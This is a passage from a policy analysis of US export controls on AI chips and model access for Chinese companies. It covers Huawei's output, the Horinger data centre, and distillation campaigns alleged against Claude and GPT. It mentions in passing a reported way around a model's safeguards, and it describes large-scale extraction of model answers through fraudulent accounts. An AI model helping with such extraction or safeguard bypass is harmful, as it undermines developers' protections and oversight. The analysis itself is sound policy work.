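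Memory may explain some of the difference. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can make |
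| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. It would also have to share that memory with other chip designers, including Alibaba and Baidu, so some of the growth at T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, could reduce Huawei's output.

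Even on the higher estimate, American licences look important. By May 2026, BIS had approved chips for China with the computing power of about 980,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds its supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). So for now, an H200 sold to Alibaba mostly adds to China's total supply of AI chips rather than replacing a Huawei sale.

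### Performance and software

Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, can do about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its next system will connect up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but data can be delayed moving between distant chips.

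The disadvantage is smaller for inference than for training. Generating an answer requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Morgan Stanley's analysts argue that buyers increasingly care about the cost of running models rather than peak speed, according to The Business Times.

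Software is the other obstacle. Huawei's platform, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, says moving models between chip platforms is costly for companies, according to Global Times (2026).

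Chinese companies have since made progress. More than ten Chinese chip makers had adapted their products to SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B model by its release in November. In a trial, Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, ran a new model entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips. The model processed 62 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), about an eighth of what China's AI services process in a day. The trial is good evidence that Chinese chips can run a model for users, but it doesn't show that they can train a leading one.

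The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham treats this claim as a question to investigate in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can already train large models, and the more important question is how much time and money the training took.

### What the forecasts of local supply measure

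In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey, Chinese technology executives said 30% of their AI chip spending went to Chinese-made chips, and they expected that share to be 46% over the next 12 months, The Business Times reports.

A rising local share of China's AI chips can come from a shortage of foreign chips, which limits what opponents of controls can conclude from this survey or from Morgan Stanley's forecast of 70% self-sufficiency by the end of the decade. Suppose China used 100 units of AI chips in 2025, of which 42 were local, in line with the bank's estimate for that year. If foreign supply fell from 58 units to 18 and Chinese production stayed the same, the local share would reach 70%, but China would have 40% less computing power. Morgan Stanley does expect Chinese production to grow, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether a rise comes from more Chinese chips or fewer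 foreign ones.

If a dollar buys less computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia, 46% of the budget will buy less than 46% of the computing power.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put its computing capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

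The researchers used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on the roofs, which show how much heat the buildings can shed and so how much electricity the servers inside can use. Four buildings with dense cooling came to 286 megawatts in total, and three of them appear to be running. The researchers then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

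Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other measures support the estimate of electricity use. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The estimate of the chips is less certain because they aren't visible from above.

The comparison is a good guide to the largest training run a company could do in one place, but not to the two countries' total computing power, because Colossus 2 is exceptional even in the United States. By the rough estimate above, Megaspeed's sites had more than twice Horinger's computing power. If Alibaba lost rentals on that scale, Horinger, one of China's largest data centres, could not replace them.

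Horinger also suggests that chips hold China back more than electricity does. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Xataka, estimates that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese data centre using domestic chips would do about 40% of the work with the same power supply. American controls on chipmaking tools and memory help explain Huawei's weakness, so that weakness is better evidence for those controls than for refusing to sell finished chips to Tencent.

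### Beijing's guidance to private buyers

Beijing has ordered private technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia's chips, according to The Business Times. Its rules for state-funded data centres are stricter. It has relied more on guidance and import controls for private companies, so it can let in some H200s when it chooses.

Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, and Brookings points out that the other three would rather not depend on a rival for chips. This helps explain why Alibaba designs its own through its T-Head unit, and it means Alibaba might have done so even if Washington had never restricted Nvidia's chips.

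Beijing's guidance to Chinese companies makes the effect of US policy hard to isolate. Even when Washington allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, Beijing discouraged or held back most purchases. Alibaba was short of American chips under both a US ban and a US licence, so US restrictions can't account for the whole shortage that supporters of denial cite. They also can't account for all the Huawei orders that opponents cite, because Beijing would have steered some buyers to Huawei anyway.

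The effect of denial is easier to test when Chinese companies rent chips abroad, because the reported guidance concerns chips inside China. However, Nvidia had already told data-centre operators to limit their Chinese business, though Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how well that worked. A Chinese company that lost a rental contract in November could have lost it because of Nvidia's instruction, the new rule or a bank's caution.

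### Chinese and American models

By some measures the gap in model quality is already small. According to Stanford University's AI Index 2026, as cited by the website *US vs China*, the gap between the top American and Chinese models is 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The figure draws on Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. Such votes can miss differences that appear only in long or difficult tasks.

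Several Chinese companies have released stronger models since then. Business Standard reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was a major step towards closing the gap between models that anyone can download and the best private ones. Tencent reported that Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models, which doesn't show how it compares with American ones. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the same week that BIS announced its rule, so the model's quality can't show the rule's effect.

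By most accounts, Chinese models are still behind American ones. In June, Brookings described them as months behind the best American models, and ByteDance's co-founder expects the gap to last for some years.

A gap of a few months does not show that the controls failed. If Carnegie is right, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on the chips that the controls were meant to deny them. That would mean the controls had a large hole, and the quality of those models would reveal little about what the companies could do without American chips. Distillation may also have narrowed the gap without much extra computing power.

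Benchmarks also measure only the best model a company can make. Serving users takes chips too, so two companies with equally good models can differ greatly in how many customers they can take. Moonshot's model attracted so many users that the company neared its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

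Computing power also determines how many experiments researchers can run, as Feith told the Senate. Suppose two laboratories each have ten ideas for improving a model, and one can test all ten at once while the other must test them one by one. Their current models may score the same, but the first will learn sooner which ideas work and can build on them. A shortage of computing power for experiments might not show up in benchmark scores for a year or more.

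Likewise, a lasting American lead would not prove that the controls work, because it could also come from money, staff or data.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful figure would be how much computing power each company gets from chips bought abroad, chips bought in China and chips rented overseas. BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Licence applications should now give it much better information about rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs know-your-customer checks or something similar to learn how Chinese companies use computing power. BIS could publish totals for each large customer without identifying the data centres.

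Comparing the number of chips T-Head and Huawei deliver with their plans before the rule would show how far local supply replaces what the companies lost. Alibaba unveiled its new processor in September 2026, before the rule, so the chip itself can't be a response to it, but production well above the September plans might be.

For training, Alibaba could report how long its next Qwen model took to train on T-Head chips, how many chips it used and how often the run failed, along with the same figures for a similar model trained on Nvidia chips. For inference, the best signs would be how many tokens companies process, what prices they charge and whether they turn users away. Changes in model quality will appear later, probably not before the second half of 2027, because models take months to develop.

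Researchers could use these figures to separate Washington's influence from Beijing's only if they also compared companies. ByteDance and Baidu, for example, face the same Chinese guidance. If ByteDance relied much more on rented chips abroad, and its models and services slowed after February 2027 while Baidu's did not, the November rule would be the most likely cause. If both slowed equally, a shortage inside China would be a better explanation.

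## Access to American AI models

Tencent needs a US licence to put H200 chips in a Singapore data centre, but its Singapore subsidiary can pay OpenAI to use models that run on newer chips. Export rules barely cover this kind of access, which depends mostly on terms of service that vary by supplier.

### What export law covers

The November 2026 rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. That control would have had little effect on ordinary customers, because people who use a model through a website or a programming interface, which connects their software to the supplier's, never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likens them to customers of cloud computing, which BIS has long left outside its controls.

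In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny every foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

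The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to strengthen its security work and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It would also have had to show that answering a foreigner's question "releases" the model's technology. Commerce could argue that someone who collects enough answers can copy the model's abilities. The Harvard essay argues that people can also reconstruct source code from a program, yet the rules don't count giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a release.

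The US government can quickly cut off access to a particular model, but it has no standing rule on which Chinese companies may use one. The November rule affects model access only through the chips in foreign data centres.

### The suppliers' terms

OpenAI restricts access by country. Its *Supported countries and territories* lists where customers may use its programming interface, and China is not included. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts that use the service, or offer it to others, outside those places. Google doesn't offer its Gemini models in mainland China either, but it says its services are available in Hong Kong and Singapore.

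Anthropic also excludes China, and in September 2025 it barred organisations controlled from an excluded country through their ownership, wherever they operate. The rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the ban also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and no major American AI company had adopted one like it before.

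Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary may find that pressure hard to resist. A subsidiary could also use Claude to help its parent build competing models. These are the same military and competitive arguments made for denying chips, but Anthropic benefits directly if the restriction holds back its competitors.

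### A subsidiary in Singapore

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had sold AI access to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The sales were legal, although the Pentagon had blacklisted all three parent companies. OpenAI said that nationality alone should not decide who gets access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, treats the sales as a gap in US export controls.

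If Tencent's Singapore subsidiary wants an AI model to answer customers' questions, OpenAI can serve it because it is in Singapore, but Anthropic will refuse because Tencent owns it. If the subsidiary wants to buy H200 chips and run a model itself, the seller needs a licence.

The same tests give different answers for other customers:

| Customer | OpenAI's country test | Anthropic's terms | An advanced Nvidia chip |
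|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent in Shenzhen | Refused | Refused | Licence needed |
| Tencent's Singapore subsidiary | Allowed | Refused | Licence needed |
| A German carmaker's Shanghai factory | Refused | Refused | Licence needed |
| Riot Games, a Los Angeles studio that Tencent owns | Allowed | Refused, read literally | No licence while the chip stays in the US |
| A Singapore start-up with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent | Allowed | Probably allowed | Licence needed since November 2026 |

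Under OpenAI's terms, Tencent's Singapore subsidiary may not share its account with the company's engineers in Shenzhen. OpenAI might not notice if it did, since staff in the same corporate group often share software and projects.

The rules are less clear for Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that BIS put on the Entity List in November. The listing may not cover a model's answers if they count as a service rather than as goods, software or technology, but a cautious supplier would probably refuse Apex anyway.

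### How distillation works

Suppliers and officials worry most about customers who use a model to train a competing model. In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

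A model trained on another model's answers benefits from computing power that somebody else paid for. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly, according to the agency's November 2026 report, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

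Alibaba researchers published a similar paper in April 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and then trained smaller Qwen models on it. This is the firmest public evidence that Alibaba has distilled American models, because the company's own staff described the work. But the paper covers small models, so it is weak evidence of how Alibaba trains its best ones.

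### The American accusations

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself, but describe it as the core of these companies' AI development.

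In one short passage, the agencies allege that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation. They give no volumes for Alibaba. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are not among the six companies.

The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. DeepSeek kept updating V3 in 2025, so the dates may be wrong rather than the accusation. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need an OpenAI account to use it.

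Anthropic has published more specific figures, counted in exchanges, each of which is one request and Claude's reply. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation attacks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to senators and White House officials, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

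| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Date of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 |

Alibaba had no comment on the letter. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic dated the campaign to between 22 April and 5 June and counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer could easily send that many requests in ordinary work, so the volume alone does not show whether the accounts were used for distillation or by Alibaba staff to write code. Either would break Anthropic's terms, but only distillation would train a rival model. The American agencies accuse MiniMax of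 doing both.

Anthropic's case therefore depends on the pattern of the requests and on who sent them. It says the three companies it named in February sent large numbers of similar requests aimed at the same few skills, and that account data led it to specific DeepSeek researchers. It also watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. This is good evidence if the records match the description, but outsiders have only Anthropic's summary and one approximate example of a request. An independent auditor could check the records without publishing any customer's data.

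Proving that a company ran a campaign would establish that it collected answers from American models, but not how much those answers improved its own model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese developers are in a position to do. The agencies infer that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' work from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

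DeepSeek had shown by January 2025 that fewer than a million examples from a stronger model could greatly improve a weaker one, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. So the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could have mattered more than one would expect from their number.

### The Chinese defence

US Commerce officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official cited by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The official also said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters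 that it was one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The two people's account is more plausible, because distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a company still needs chips and skilled engineers to train on the model outputs it collects. But neither side has published a measurement.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI restricts customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract. Opening accounts with false details could break the law, however the customer uses the output.

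Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. Reuters reports that some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. That suggests they were unsure of the limits, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a campaign directed from Beijing.

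American companies also train their models on the output of competitors' models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output this way, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. These cases make it harder for American companies to call the practice theft. The security complaint remains that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and end up with the Chinese army or police.

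Reuters notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls because it lets Chinese developers build on American models. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls more important, since doing it at scale takes advanced chips. Anthropic is right that developers still need chips, but distillation also lets them get more out of each one, so the controls give the US a smaller lead than they would without it.

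### What Congress has proposed

In April 2026, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models, and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In June, two senators planned an amendment to the defence bill with the same aim. A milder October bill would ask the government's standards institute to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

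The three measures that negotiators cleared for the defence bill in December concern chips and chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Huizenga's proposal would punish companies for copying. As The Straits Times describes the proposal, it would not require a licence to sell access, so OpenAI could presumably keep serving Tencent in Singapore.

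### Ownership as a test for chips and for models

Chip rules and Anthropic's terms both consider a customer's ownership as well as its location, but their ownership thresholds differ. Anthropic's is more than 50%, while BIS's suspended affiliates rule starts at exactly 50%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the company adds together the stakes of several Chinese owners, as the BIS rule does. A joint venture exactly half owned by a Chinese company wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold, though Anthropic could still refuse it on the ground that the Chinese partner controls it.

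Screening customers is harder for an AI developer than for a chip seller, which has a few large customers and months to examine each one. Even so, Nvidia told the government that every buyer carried a low risk of diversion. An AI developer may have millions of accounts, many of them small. It can check a business register when a company signs a large contract, but it can't investigate the shareholders of everyone who pays for a subscription. When Commerce ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners in June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

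The ownership test shuts out some customers who pose little danger. Riot Games, which Tencent owns, makes video games in California, and the Chinese army would probably gain little if Riot's designers used Claude. The risk that Tencent might pass on Riot's access would be a reason to monitor the account rather than refuse service, and OpenAI serves a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore.

The ownership test also misses the customers that worry Anthropic most. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began more than seven months after the ownership ban, through accounts that presumably didn't name Alibaba as their owner. A company can also avoid the test by moving abroad. The start-up Manus had its headquarters in Singapore when Beijing forced it to undo its sale to Meta, so the Chinese state still had power over a company that an ownership test might treat as Singaporean.

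AI developers such as OpenAI receive every request their customers send and can close an account at once, whereas Nvidia can't see what a buyer does with an H200 after delivering it. The three agencies recommend that developers use this access to spot unusual traffic and to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Altering answers is risky, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

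This makes OpenAI's policy easier to defend than a sale of chips to the same subsidiary. When a Tencent unit signs a contract in its own name, OpenAI can examine how it uses the models, and refusing the contract might push some of that use into accounts nobody can trace. But this defence holds only if OpenAI does examine the use, and no law requires it to do so or to tell the government what it finds.
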